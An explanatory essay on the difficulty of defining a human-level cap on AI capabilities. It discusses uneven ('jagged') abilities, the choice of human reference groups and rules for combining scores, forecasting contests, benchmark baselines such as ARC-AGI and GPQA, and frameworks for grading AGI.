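# Uneven AI Capabilities and the Problem of a Single Human-Level Ceiling

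## What a human-level cap is and why uneven ability complicates it

A human-level cap is a rule that an AI system may not outperform humans, however the rule defines "humans". It is meant to keep AI systems within a range that people already know how to supervise. Engineers can review each other's code, and courts and auditors have long practice in checking people's work. Nobody has comparable practice in checking a system that reasons better than everyone available to check it. Some proposals would test a finished system and bar it if it scored too high, while cognitive emulation would restrict a system to imitating the way people reason.

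Where the cap is set matters a great deal to a developer who accepts one while rivals do not. If it is too high, it leaves the danger it was meant to remove, and if it is too low, the developer gives up customers and influence for no benefit, because rivals build the dangerous system anyway.

How much a developer gives up by accepting a low cap depends on the field. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate conservatively that the computing cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. A capped developer could therefore keep lowering its prices for ordinary work, though its competitors could too. The report makes an exception for adversarial situations such as cyber-defence, where only the strongest models may be good enough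 because the defender has to keep up with the attacker's system. A defender whose model is capped at human level is in trouble against an attacker whose model is not, however cheap the defender's model is to run. A developer acting alone therefore has reason to want a cap that applies only in fields where greater ability is dangerous, which requires knowing how its system compares with people in each field.

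### Jaggedness

An AI system's abilities do not all rise together, so one comparison with people is not enough to tell whether it has reached human level. This unevenness, measured against the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses, is usually called jaggedness. In 1988, before the term was in use, the roboticist Hans Moravec remarked that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. This contrast is known as Moravec's paradox. One common explanation is that evolution had millions of years to refine sight and movement but very little time to refine abstract reasoning, so the effort a person feels is a poor guide to how hard a task is for a machine.

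The word "jagged" comes from an experiment with management consultants, first reported in a September 2023 working paper. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, randomly assigned 758 staff of Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with the language model GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short overview of how to prompt it. On 18 tasks within the model's abilities, the consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better answers. On another task, which the researchers chose because it was beyond the model's abilities, the consultants with AI were 19% less likely to reach a correct solution than those without it. Tasks on either side of this "jagged technological frontier" could look about equally hard to the consultants.

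The researchers picked the failing task on purpose, so the result shows that such tasks exist but gives little evidence of how common they are. The experiment also compared people using a model with people not using one, whereas a cap requires comparing the model alone with people. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) use "jaggedness" in the sense of this second comparison in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*. They point out that people are uneven too, and they count a model as smooth if its peaks and valleys match the human ones. Jaggedness in this sense is a departure from the human pattern, so it depends on which humans the model is compared with.

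Human abilities are also correlated, and examiners rely on this. Someone who can prove theorems can almost certainly do long division, so nobody checks. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell observes in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, that inferring one skill from a similar one fails for AI. This is a problem for any cap based on a handful of tests.

By late 2026 the spread in AI abilities was very wide. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture from 1859 concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, and was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*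 (Williams, 2026) reported that independent mathematicians announced the next day that several separate proof-checkers had verified it.

Language models' ability is uneven even within mathematics. In August 2026, days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, called the results extraordinarily impressive but doubted that language models were better than all humans at all aspects of the subject. He argued that models work so much faster than people that, if they were better at everything, they would have produced far more results. The Riemann proof is a greater achievement than any Gowers was considering, but it does not answer his argument, which is about the number of results.

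AI models still read analogue clocks less accurately than people do, though schools teach the skill to small children. ClockBench, a test launched in September 2025, consists of 180 analogue clock faces. Five people read them correctly 89.1% of the time, and the best of eleven models scored 13.3%. *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the best model had reached 66.7% a year later. Five people is a small sample for a human baseline, and the gap is closing quickly, but it was still more than 20 points in September 2026.

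Some of an AI system's apparent weaknesses come partly from the way it is tested. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about networks, but scored poorly on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of two-dimensional puzzle games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to how the test ran the model. Scores tripled once the model could keep its earlier reasoning and condense a long history of play. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* records that five weeks later a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% in a standard set-up that let it carry notes forward. This kind of error is worse for a cap than ordinary measurement error because it runs in one direction. A poor test set-up makes a system look weaker than it is, so a system above the cap can be judged to be under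 it.

### Three choices

A capability profile lists a system's results in each field separately. To make it possible to judge from a profile whether a system exceeds the cap, whoever writes the cap has to choose a reference group (the people whose performance sets the bar), a set of tasks, and a rule for combining the results.

Morris and colleagues see two main candidates for the reference group, a representative sample of adults and a sample of experts. Data on average adults are easier to find, but experts are the better comparison where safety is at stake, for instance in coding skill that bears on cybersecurity. The two standards can be very different. Most adults know almost no organic chemistry, so a system at the 99th percentile of adults might still know less than a working chemist. Researchers who use existing benchmarks often adopt a reference group without deciding which one they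 want. In a worked example by Morris and colleagues, the human scores in mathematics come from entrants to a selective competition, whom they treat as experts, while the scores in visual reasoning represent people in general, so "above average" is a quite different standard in the two areas.

A human-level cap also needs to specify which tools the comparison group can use, and from what date. Morris and colleagues compare models with unaided people, but acknowledge that in practice both use calculators, search engines and many other tools. Genewein and colleagues add that people become more capable as their technology improves, so human performance is not a fixed standard. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it. To rule this out, their report defines human level by today's median individual and superintelligence by large groups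 of experts with the technology of 2010. Without a fixed date, a cap would rise whenever people got better AI assistants, and would therefore restrain very little.

The set of tasks can come from psychology, occupations or actual use, all of which Morris and colleagues discuss. Psychological theories of cognition offer a manageable ten to twenty broad abilities, but nobody has shown that a model's score on such an ability predicts what it can do in practice. Occupational databases are closer to real work but list as many as 14,000 skills, too many to test. Records of what people use AI for change with the economy and lag behind what models can already do. The Remote Labor Index uses whole freelance projects as its tasks. Whatever the source, coarse categories can hide an unusually strong ability. A cap that tested "mathematics" as one field could average research-level proof with weaker areas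 and produce a moderate score.

Mitchell describes a further difficulty with tests written for people. A bar exam rests on the assumption that the candidate has not memorised a large part of the internet, so a model's passing score may not predict what the same score would predict for a person. A cap based on such exams could stop a system whose only strength is having memorised a lot of text, and it would not limit performance on tasks that the exams leave out.

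### One profile under three rules

The rule for combining results across fields can change whether a system exceeds the cap, even when everyone agrees on the people and the tasks. Suppose the cap is the 90th percentile, so a system may not outperform more than 90% of the reference group. System A scores at the 99.9th, 60th and 5th percentiles in three fields, while System B scores at the 55th in all three.

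| Rule: forbid the system if this number is above 90 | System A (99.9, 60, 5) | System B (55, 55, 55) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 5, permitted | 55, permitted |
| Mean | about 55, permitted | 55, permitted |
| Maximum | 99.9, forbidden | 55, permitted |

Only the maximum distinguishes A from B. They have the same mean, even though A outperforms all but one person in a thousand at something, while B outperforms hardly anyone by much at anything.

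The lenient rules stay lenient as A improves. Under the minimum, A could become the best in the world in its first two fields and remain legal as long as its third field stayed at or below the 90th percentile. Under the mean, a third field stuck at the 5th percentile holds the average to about 68 at most. Under both rules, a weakness in one field can keep a system legal while it improves in others, so a developer who wanted to stay under the cap would have a reason to leave the weakness alone, or even to train it in. A longer list of fields makes the mean even more lenient, since a system at the 99.9th percentile in one field and the 55th in nineteen others averages about 57.

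The tie between A and B also depends partly on the choice of scale. Near the top of the percentile range, a small step in rank can be a large step in ability. If scores in each field follow a normal distribution, they can instead be measured in standard deviations from the average. A's results become roughly +3.1, +0.25 and −1.6, with a mean of about +0.57, which corresponds to the 71st percentile. B stays at the 55th. Both systems would still fall under a cap at the 90th percentile, but a cap at the 65th would allow A if percentiles were averaged and stop it if standard deviations were.

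Capping the maximum has the opposite fault of being too strict. Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, pointed out that because skills develop at different rates, an AI that finally had every human skill would be far past human level in many of them, such as arithmetic. If the cap covers arithmetic, it forbids even a pocket calculator. The rule is workable only if it applies to a short list of fields in which exceeding people is dangerous, and most of the argument is then about which fields to list.

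The rules give very different answers when applied to the models of late 2026. The maximum rule would forbid a system that can prove the Riemann hypothesis if the list of abilities included mathematical research. The minimum rule would permit the same system if the list included clock reading and the system read clocks no better than the best model on ClockBench.

### Expert level in every field

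If the cap applies to a system's maximum ability and is set at the level of a human expert, the system may be as good as an expert in every field but no better. No living person could match such a system across all fields, even though some person could match it in each one.

One person in ten is at or above the 90th percentile in a given field. If abilities in different fields were independent, one person in a thousand would reach that level in three fields, and one in ten billion would reach it in ten, which is fewer than one person on Earth. Human abilities are correlated, so the true figures are less extreme. But expertise takes years of training, and nobody lives long enough to become an expert in medicine, law, structural engineering and thirty other professions. A system at expert level in all of them would have broader expertise than any individual, even if it were no better than the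 experts in each field.

In Remark V of *From AGI to ASI* (June 2026), Genewein and colleagues concede that a system at human-expert level across a broad set of tasks, and not above it, would arguably already be a form of superintelligence. They place it between their two main categories. The lower category, artificial general intelligence (AGI), has roughly human breadth of ability, which they set at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. The upper category, artificial superintelligence, outperforms large groups of experts at virtually everything. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* sets a lower threshold for superhuman AI. It uses "full" AGI as a synonym for superhuman general-purpose AI, and defines it as performance at or above top expert level on essentially all human cognitive tasks, plus the ability to acquire new skills.

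Breadth matters for safety because difficult projects combine skills. Morris and colleagues note that planning a biological attack or a serious intrusion into a computer network takes reasoning, coding and subject knowledge together. People with those skills usually have to be recruited into a team and trust each other, while a single broad system needs no team. The system can also run faster than a person, and its operator can start thousands of identical copies. Genewein and colleagues expect these advantages to grow with computing power. A percentile for the quality of one answer doesn't measure breadth, speed or the number of copies.

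### Floors and peaks

Most definitions of "human level" were intended to mark a milestone, not to set a cap. A system reaches the milestone when it has caught up with people everywhere, or nearly everywhere, so the test concerns the floor of its ability profile, the lowest entry. Morris and colleagues say so directly, and treat a system's level of AGI as a floor above which some abilities may spike. A cap concerns the peak of the profile, because a system exceeds it by passing people in any area that counts.

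If the bar is set at the median person (the 50th percentile), System A has not reached human level, because its third field falls below the bar, but it still breaks a human-level cap, because its other two fields are above it. Turning a definition of AGI into a prohibition ("no system may reach human level") in effect means judging a system by its weakest field, which permits System A and any improvement to its strong fields. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be already superhuman on many tasks. If they are right, a ban on AGI would take effect only after a system had surpassed people in many fields.

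A floor is still worth measuring. Morris and colleagues suggest that a very jagged system may depend on people to bridge its gaps, and so may pose less risk of escaping human control than a smooth one that can carry out a long plan alone. They also think that a model with a low enough floor is unlikely to change society much, even if it is very good at mathematics. But they warn that once the floor passes some level, which they do not know, peaks in particular fields could bring major changes long before the floor reaches AGI. The floor captures part of the risk from a system that acts by itself, but it is almost irrelevant to the risk of a person using a system's single best skill to do harm, because the person can supply whatever the system lacks.

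## Human bars in forecasting contests and benchmarks

Forecasting shows unusually clearly how the choice of human comparison group affects the result. People and AI systems answer the same questions before anyone knows the answers, so a model cannot have memorised them. Metaculus, a website that runs forecasting tournaments, has compared AI systems with the public, regular competitors and professionals, and the result depends heavily on the group.

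### How Metaculus scores forecasts

Metaculus bases all its scores on the logarithmic score, ln p, where p is the probability a forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. A forecaster who was certain and right scores 0. On yes-or-no questions, all other forecasts score below 0, and the rule penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A forecaster who gave 1% to the outcome that occurred scores −4.6, and one who gave 0.1% scores −6.9. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* uses a fair die to show why this rule rewards honesty. The true probability of rolling a six is about 17%. A forecaster who gives that probability scores −0.45 on average, while one who gives 5% scores −0.54.

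Log scores also depend on how hard the questions are, so tournaments use the Peer score, which is a forecaster's average lead over everyone else on the same question, multiplied by 100. For forecaster i among N forecasters:

Peer score = 100 × [1/(N − 1)] × Σ (ln pᵢ − ln pⱼ), summed over all the other forecasters j

The Peer scores on any question add up to zero, so a score depends on who else took part. If a thousand careless people join, every careful forecaster's score goes up, so a cap could not be set as a fixed Peer score. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog post from July 2026, argues more generally that forecasting skill has no absolute scale, since anyone can always be right about whether the sun will rise. Scores are meaningful only once a familiar group, such as the general public or CIA analysts, has answered the same questions.

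Tournament rank depends on the sum of a forecaster's Peer scores, and each unanswered question scores zero. Rank therefore reflects persistence as well as skill, and whether a bot beats the median human can depend on which people are counted. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that a bot running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked 33rd against 1,130 people in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to people and machines. That put it in the top 3%, but it also ranked 33rd, below the median, against the 54 regulars who had forecast on most of the questions. Everyone ahead of it was a regular, and most of the people behind it had answered too few questions to build up a score. The bot would therefore exceed a cap set at the median entrant but not one set at the median regular.

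### The Metaculus Cup and the professionals

In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the summer Metaculus Cup. No AI had won it before, as Agence France-Presse reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. In the spring Cup, two people had finished ahead of the best AI system.

De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, considers such results closer to exhibitions than to strict head-to-head competitions. He works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company whose system came third in the spring, so his caution runs against his own interest. In late August, when he wrote, AI systems held five of the top ten places. He thinks their main advantage is capacity. A model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week, and for one Cup question Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government documents. He also notes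 that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and check their analysis. The human results in the Cup therefore partly reflect help from AI.

The winner of a forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants is usually both skilled and lucky, so first place is weak evidence that a system is better than the best human forecaster.

Metaculus runs a more controlled comparison in its FutureEval series, where a team of ten professional forecasters answers the same questions as a team of the ten best bots. Metaculus chooses the professionals, called Pros, for their record on the site and for explaining their reasoning well. In the spring 2026 round, which *FutureEval Spring Results* describes, it chose the bots by their scores on separate questions, so a bot could not get onto the team through lucky forecasts on the shared ones. The two teams forecast 99 questions on subjects such as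 petrol prices, company filings and global temperatures. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

The head-to-head score on a question is 100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ Pro team's probability), using the probabilities the teams gave to the outcome that occurred. In the summer 2026 round, the Pros led by an average of 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). This means the bots gave the true outcome a probability about 0.3% lower than the Pros did, in relative terms. If the Pros gave it 60%, a typical bot forecast would be 59.8%. In the second quarter of 2025, the Pros led by 20.03 points, which corresponds to a bot forecast of about 49% against the Pros' 60%.

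The summer gap is far too small to establish which team was better. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 93% of the time. The Pros still did well individually. Wilson found that four of them finished above every bot and that they took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

A cap set at each of these bars would give the following verdicts:

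| Bar | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Median Cup entrant | Claude Sonnet 4.5 bot, 33rd against 1,130 people | Forbidden |
| Median regular Cup entrant | The same bot, 33rd against 54 people | Permitted |
| Team of professionals | Ten best bots, 0.26 points behind | Too close to tell |
| Best professional | Best single bot, behind four Pros | Permitted |
| Best person in the Cup | AI in the top two places | Forbidden |

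The last two rows cover the best human in the same summer, but their results differ. The contests used different people, questions and scoring, and the top bot may also have differed.

The spring comparison with professionals was inconclusive, even with 99 questions and ten professionals on call for months. The 95% confidence interval for the bots' score ran from −4.87 to +2.37, which is consistent with either a clear Pro lead or a modest bot lead. If a rule barred the release of bots that were better than the Pros, the outcome would therefore depend on who had the burden of proof. A regulator that had to prove the bots were better could not have blocked them, while a developer that had to prove they were no better could not have released them.

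In the spring round, the Pros had three days for each question and could see each other's forecasts and discuss them in comments. The bots had an hour and a half and could not see the Pros' forecasts. "Professional level" here means the level of ten professionals who confer, which is harder to beat than one professional working alone.

Pooling can also improve AI forecasts. In the spring, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the Pros, while the team of ten bots scored −1.25. Bigger teams did worse, and in the summer the pooled forecast of all 274 bots scored −12.08. A cap enforced by testing systems one at a time would miss an operator who combines several permitted systems into a better one.

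Results also vary by question type, though the samples are small. In the spring, the bots trailed on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions but led by 3.47 points on numerical ones. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) considers AI equal to or better than the top humans on traditional questions but sees conditional forecasts as an open problem. Conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash, are often more useful for making decisions.

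A separate benchmark, ForecastBench, uses superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, as its human standard. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that in October 2025 the best language model had a Brier score of 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081. The Brier score is the average squared error of a forecast, so lower is better. The median member of the public ranked 22nd, well behind the best models. The best models would therefore have exceeded a cap set at the public median, but not one set at superforecaster level. By July 2026 it was doubtful that even the superforecaster cap would still hold, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

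Good Judgment disputes this finding in *Not So Fast*, though it has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' forecasts. Its more substantial objection is that an AI system anchored to market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves. In its example, superforecasters barely changed their forecast after news that contained no real signal from the US Federal Reserve, and they were right. It also reports that language models have not matched superforecasters in its work for clients, but admits that the sample is small. Its appeal to the Pros' large lead on Metaculus is weaker, because that lead had almost disappeared by the spring of 2026.

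### Three human scores on ARC-AGI-1

Benchmarks with fixed answers have the same problem with reference groups, and their human scores are often harder to interpret because studies used different questions. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid.

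Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% on the benchmark in November 2025. Published human figures include 64.2%, 77% and 98%, so the model scored above the first and below the other two.

The 64.2% comes from *H-ARC* (2024), in which LeGris, Vong and colleagues gave the public puzzles to 1,729 people recruited online through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants averaged 64.2% on the public evaluation set and 76.2% on the easier training set, each of which has 400 puzzles. ARC Prize, the organisation that now runs the benchmark, lists 77% for the average Mechanical Turk worker, very close to the training-set result. The choice of puzzles could therefore account for most of the difference between 64.2% and 77%, with no change in the kind of people tested.

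The 98% is ARC Prize's figure for a human panel, and counting a puzzle as solved when anyone solves it can raise a score greatly. Crowd workers in the H-ARC study averaged 64.2% individually on the evaluation puzzles, but 790 of the 800 puzzles across both sets, or almost 99%, had at least one solver. Individuals can also score this high without a panel rule. ARC Prize's technical report for 2024 describes two people who scored 97% and 98% on a private set of puzzles. Some people are much better at this than the average crowd worker, but the two groups worked on different puzzles, so we can't tell exactly how much of the gap is due to ability.

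Gemini 3 Pro's 75% comes from yet another set of puzzles, which ARC Prize keeps mostly hidden. The model had two attempts at each puzzle and the H-ARC participants had three, so the crowd workers would have scored no higher with two, and probably lower. The model was probably better than an average crowd worker and clearly worse than the two strong testers. A more exact comparison would require people and the model to attempt the same puzzles under the same rules.

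### Experts and non-experts on GPQA Diamond

GPQA Diamond consists of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Rein, Hou and colleagues built it for *GPQA* (2023) to be hard even for clever people with a search engine. In published results, experts scored 81.2% and 69.7%, and skilled non-experts scored 21.9%.

The non-experts scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four options because the researchers selected questions that most non-experts had failed. Two experts in the subject and three non-experts, who were experts in other fields, tried each question in a larger pool. The researchers kept a question for the Diamond set if the experts agreed with the official answer, with some allowance for mistakes they admitted, and most of the non-experts got it wrong. Across the larger pool, the non-experts scored 34%, despite having web access and spending more than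 half an hour per question on average.

The same selection raised the experts' score from about 65% on the larger pool to 81.2% on the Diamond questions, mostly because the researchers had dropped many of the questions the experts got wrong. A cap based on the Diamond score would be about 16 points higher than one based on the larger pool, for the same experts.

OpenAI obtained the 69.7% figure in 2024 by giving the finished set to newly recruited experts with doctorates. Their answers did not affect which questions were in the set, so this is probably the better estimate of what a fresh expert would score. But OpenAI published very little about how many experts took part, how it found them, or how much time and help they had. Its model o1 scored about 77% that September. OpenAI presented this as the first time a model had surpassed human experts on the benchmark, which it could not have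 done if it had compared o1 with the original experts, who scored 81.2%.

By late 2025 the leading models scored above both expert figures on GPQA Diamond, so the choice between them no longer mattered for those models. Gemini 3 Pro scored about 92% there but was still well below the strong testers on ARC-AGI-1. A cap at expert level would therefore forbid the model if it were measured by the science test but permit it if it were measured by the puzzles.

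### The second-best player on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaced static puzzles with small games that come without instructions. Players have to experiment to find out what the controls do and how to win. ARC Prize tested the games on members of the public who had never seen them, and used the player who needed the second-fewest actions as the human baseline.

A system's score on a level depends on its efficiency relative to that baseline:

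Level score = (baseline actions ÷ system's actions)²

A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline player gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Using fewer actions than the baseline earns little or no extra credit. An unsolved level scores zero, and later levels count for more than earlier ones. At launch, the leading models all scored below 1%, while ARC Prize listed human performance as 100%.

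Critics objected that an ordinary person would not score 100%, since the second-best player in a group of ten has beaten eight of the others. Someone who finished every level with 50% more actions than the baseline would score only 44%, and many testers did not finish every game. In games where different people set the baseline on different levels, nobody may have reached 100% across the whole game. Critics also complained that people saw a coloured screen while models typically received the grid as text, and that ARC Prize did not allow developers to add software tailored to the games.

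ARC Prize argues that using the second-best player as the baseline guards against a single lucky or exceptional run, and that the testers were ordinary people playing the games for the first time. It squares the ratio to penalise systems that find the answer by trying everything. On tailored software, it argues that a generally intelligent system should be able to learn a new game without a programmer's help, as the testers did. These are good reasons for a test of whether AI has caught up with people at learning, but they are less convincing for a cap, where the high baseline would work in developers' favour.

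GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. If it had solved every level with the same relative efficiency, it would have needed about 26% more actions than the second-best player. That could easily be better than the median tester, yet a reader who sees 62.7% next to a human score of 100% would naturally conclude that the model is still well below people. A cap at ARC Prize's baseline would allow the model, since it scored well below that level. A cap at the median tester might forbid it, but the headline figures are not enough to tell.

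### What a sound baseline requires

Wei, Paskov and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, a position paper for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. They concluded that existing methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to support many claims of superhuman performance. Typical faults were small samples, participants chosen because they were easy to find, and different test conditions for people and models. Many studies also reported too little for others to judge or repeat the comparison.

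Their first recommendation is to decide which population the baseline should represent and then to sample from it. Mechanical Turk workers are neither a random sample of adults nor experts, so using their scores to represent "humans" requires justification. The sample also has to be large enough. Suppose individual scores on a test have a standard deviation of 15 points. With five participants, as in the clock-reading test ClockBench, the 95% confidence interval for the average would be about plus or minus 19 points. With a hundred, it would be about plus or minus 3.

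Pay affects how hard people try. Crowd workers who earn a small fixed sum have a reason to finish quickly, so their scores may reflect haste more than ability. The GPQA researchers paid roughly $95 an hour on average, with bonuses for correct answers, to find out what capable people could do when they tried. Wei and colleagues recommend reporting compensation and checking the quality of participants' work.

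They also want people and models to face the same items under comparable instructions, time limits and access to tools. The same conditions aren't always fair, since three days is generous for a model and reasonable for a person with a job. But a professional with three days, a search engine and nine colleagues sets a much higher bar than the same professional working alone for an hour.

The size of the panel can matter as much as the quality of its members. The experts OpenAI recruited answered 69.7% of questions correctly. If three such experts made their mistakes independently, at least two would be right on 78% of the questions, and at least one would be right on 97%. o1's score of 77% would then be above that of a single expert, just below that of a majority of three, and far below that of a panel credited whenever any member is right. Real experts tend to find the same questions hard,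 so the true gains from adding experts would be smaller.

These choices also create a conflict of interest under a cap. The developer would benefit from a high human score, whereas a company advertising superhuman performance benefits from a low one. It could get a high score honestly by hiring excellent people, paying them well, giving them plenty of time and counting the best answer. Someone other than the developer would therefore have to choose the participants and the panel rule, preferably before the model is tested.

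Disclosure would at least make such choices visible. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, requires developers to state the number of human participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Developers must also report any differences between the human and AI tests. A developer without a human baseline must explain why a comparison would be inappropriate or infeasible and offer another reference point, such as expert judgement or the scores of earlier models. A human-level cap has no such fallback, because it cannot be applied without a human score.

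## Two definitions of AGI graded against people

A benchmark compares a system with people on one kind of task. Judging whether a system has reached human level overall requires combining many such comparisons, and two definitions of AGI set out how to do this. Google DeepMind's definition ranks a system by percentile among people who have the relevant skill. The other, whose lead author works at the Center for AI Safety, adds up points across ten mental abilities. Both were written to track progress towards AGI, but a law against building AGI that used either definition would turn it into a cap on capabilities.

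### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviews nine earlier definitions and criticizes many of them for not specifying which tasks count or which people a system should be compared with. It proposes a scale instead of a single threshold. The scale grades a system on how well it does a task compared with people (performance) and on the range of tasks it can do at that standard (generality).

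| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard |
| 2, Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3, Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4, Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults | AlphaGo | None |
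| 5, Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold | None |

Level 0 is for software that is not AI, such as calculators. A cap written in these terms would not apply to calculators, even though they are better than anyone at arithmetic.

The percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. Todd's practical reason for comparing AI with skilled people, in *Do we already have AGI?*, is that employers fill most jobs with specialists, not people picked at random.

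Deciding who counts as skilled is hard, though. The median person who can get by in two languages translates far worse than the median professional translator, and either group could set the bar for translation. A developer under a cap would want professionals to set it. Morris and colleagues seem to depart from their own standard when they rate DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022, as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw. Most people can't draw well, and the rating might have been lower if the comparison had been with working illustrators.

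An AI has to perform at a given level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills, to reach that level as a general system. Physical tasks don't count. Morris and colleagues decline to specify what share of tasks counts as "most". They expect it to be very high but probably below 100%, because people are also inconsistent across tasks and still count as generally intelligent. They want testers to keep adding new tasks, since nobody could list everything a general system can do.

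The missing number determines how much a system's weak fields matter. Suppose the benchmark has 100 tasks. A system's weakest task sets its level if it has to pass all 100, its 11th-weakest if it has to pass 90, and its 50th-weakest if it has to pass 51. Better results on its strongest tasks would not raise its level in any of these cases. In September 2023, the leading language models were already Competent at short essays and simple coding, but Morris and colleagues placed them at Level 1 overall. According to Todd, a 2025 update of the paper left AI at that level.

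The scale also has only two grades of breadth, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticise this in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), as Lassiter and Bent (2026) note in *Defining AI Agents*. Their alternative has five grades:

1. one task, such as a single game
2. a family of related tasks
3. several different domains
4. most human cognitive domains
5. all human cognitive domains

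A cap based on these grades could limit breadth separately from skill. For instance, it could allow expert performance in several domains but not in most.

### Jaggedness profiles and the jaggedness index

A single level conceals how far a system's strengths rise above it. The January 2026 paper on jaggedness, which shares two authors with *Levels of AGI*, offers a way to show this. Morris and colleagues turn each test result into a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the model is above or below the human average, and then clip it:

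z′ᵢ = max(−C, min(C, (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ))

Here xᵢ is the model's score on task i, and μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of the human scores. With C = 3, any result above +3 becomes 3 and any result below −3 becomes −3. The list of clipped scores is the jaggedness profile, and the jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of that list:

J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (z′ᵢ − z̄′)² ]

N is the number of tasks and z̄′ is the mean of the clipped scores. J runs from 0 to C. A model with J = 0 is equally far above or below people on every task.

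Morris and colleagues work through an example with two of Google's models and two tests. On AIME 2025, a 15-problem mathematics competition, the human average was 6.24, with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, so its z-score is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99. On ARC-AGI-1, a visual reasoning test, the human average was 64.2%, with a standard deviation of 22.8 points. The model scored 41%, a z-score of −1.02.

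| Model | Mathematics | Visual reasoning | Mean | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, J is half the gap between the z-scores. J fell because the newer model gained 1.49 standard deviations in visual reasoning and only 0.30 in mathematics.

The mismatch between the two reference groups, competition entrants for mathematics and crowd workers for visual reasoning, affects J as well as the separate scores. Suppose the mathematics reference group were ordinary adults instead, and they solved half a problem on average, with a standard deviation of one. Both models would then be more than 12 standard deviations above the average, and clipping would reduce both scores to 3. J would be 2.01 for the older model and 1.26 for the newer one, and the profile would no longer show the improvement in mathematics.

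Clipping is sensible because without it a few extreme results could dominate the index, and a task that no human can do could produce an infinite score. Morris and colleagues admit that the limit is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to the 99th or 99.9th percentile of people. But anyone setting a cap on AI capabilities needs to know how high a system's peaks are, and a clipped profile gives the same value to a system 3 standard deviations above people and one 30 above.

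In the worked example, even perfect test scores fall below the clip. A perfect AIME score gives a z-score of only 2.50, so the score can't distinguish a model that can solve every competition problem from one that can also prove the Riemann hypothesis. A perfect ARC-AGI-1 score gives 1.57, roughly the 94th percentile if human scores follow a normal distribution, so no system could exceed a cap at the 95th percentile. *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3* reports a score of 90.5% for GPT-5.2 Pro on the same test, which would be a z-score of about 1.15 out of a possible 1.57.

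The example also shows how much the combining rule matters for real models. Suppose a cap forbids any system whose result is above 1.28, the z-score of the 90th percentile:

| Number compared with 1.28 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | −1.02, permitted | 0.47, permitted |
| Mean | 0.49, permitted | 1.38, forbidden |
| Maximum | 1.99, forbidden | 2.29, forbidden |

Two tasks are far too few to draw a conclusion from, and Morris and colleagues offer the numbers only as an illustration. J would make a very bad cap. A limit of J = 1 would forbid Gemini 2.5 Pro but permit Gemini 3 Pro, which is better at both tasks. It would also permit a system that was vastly superhuman at everything.

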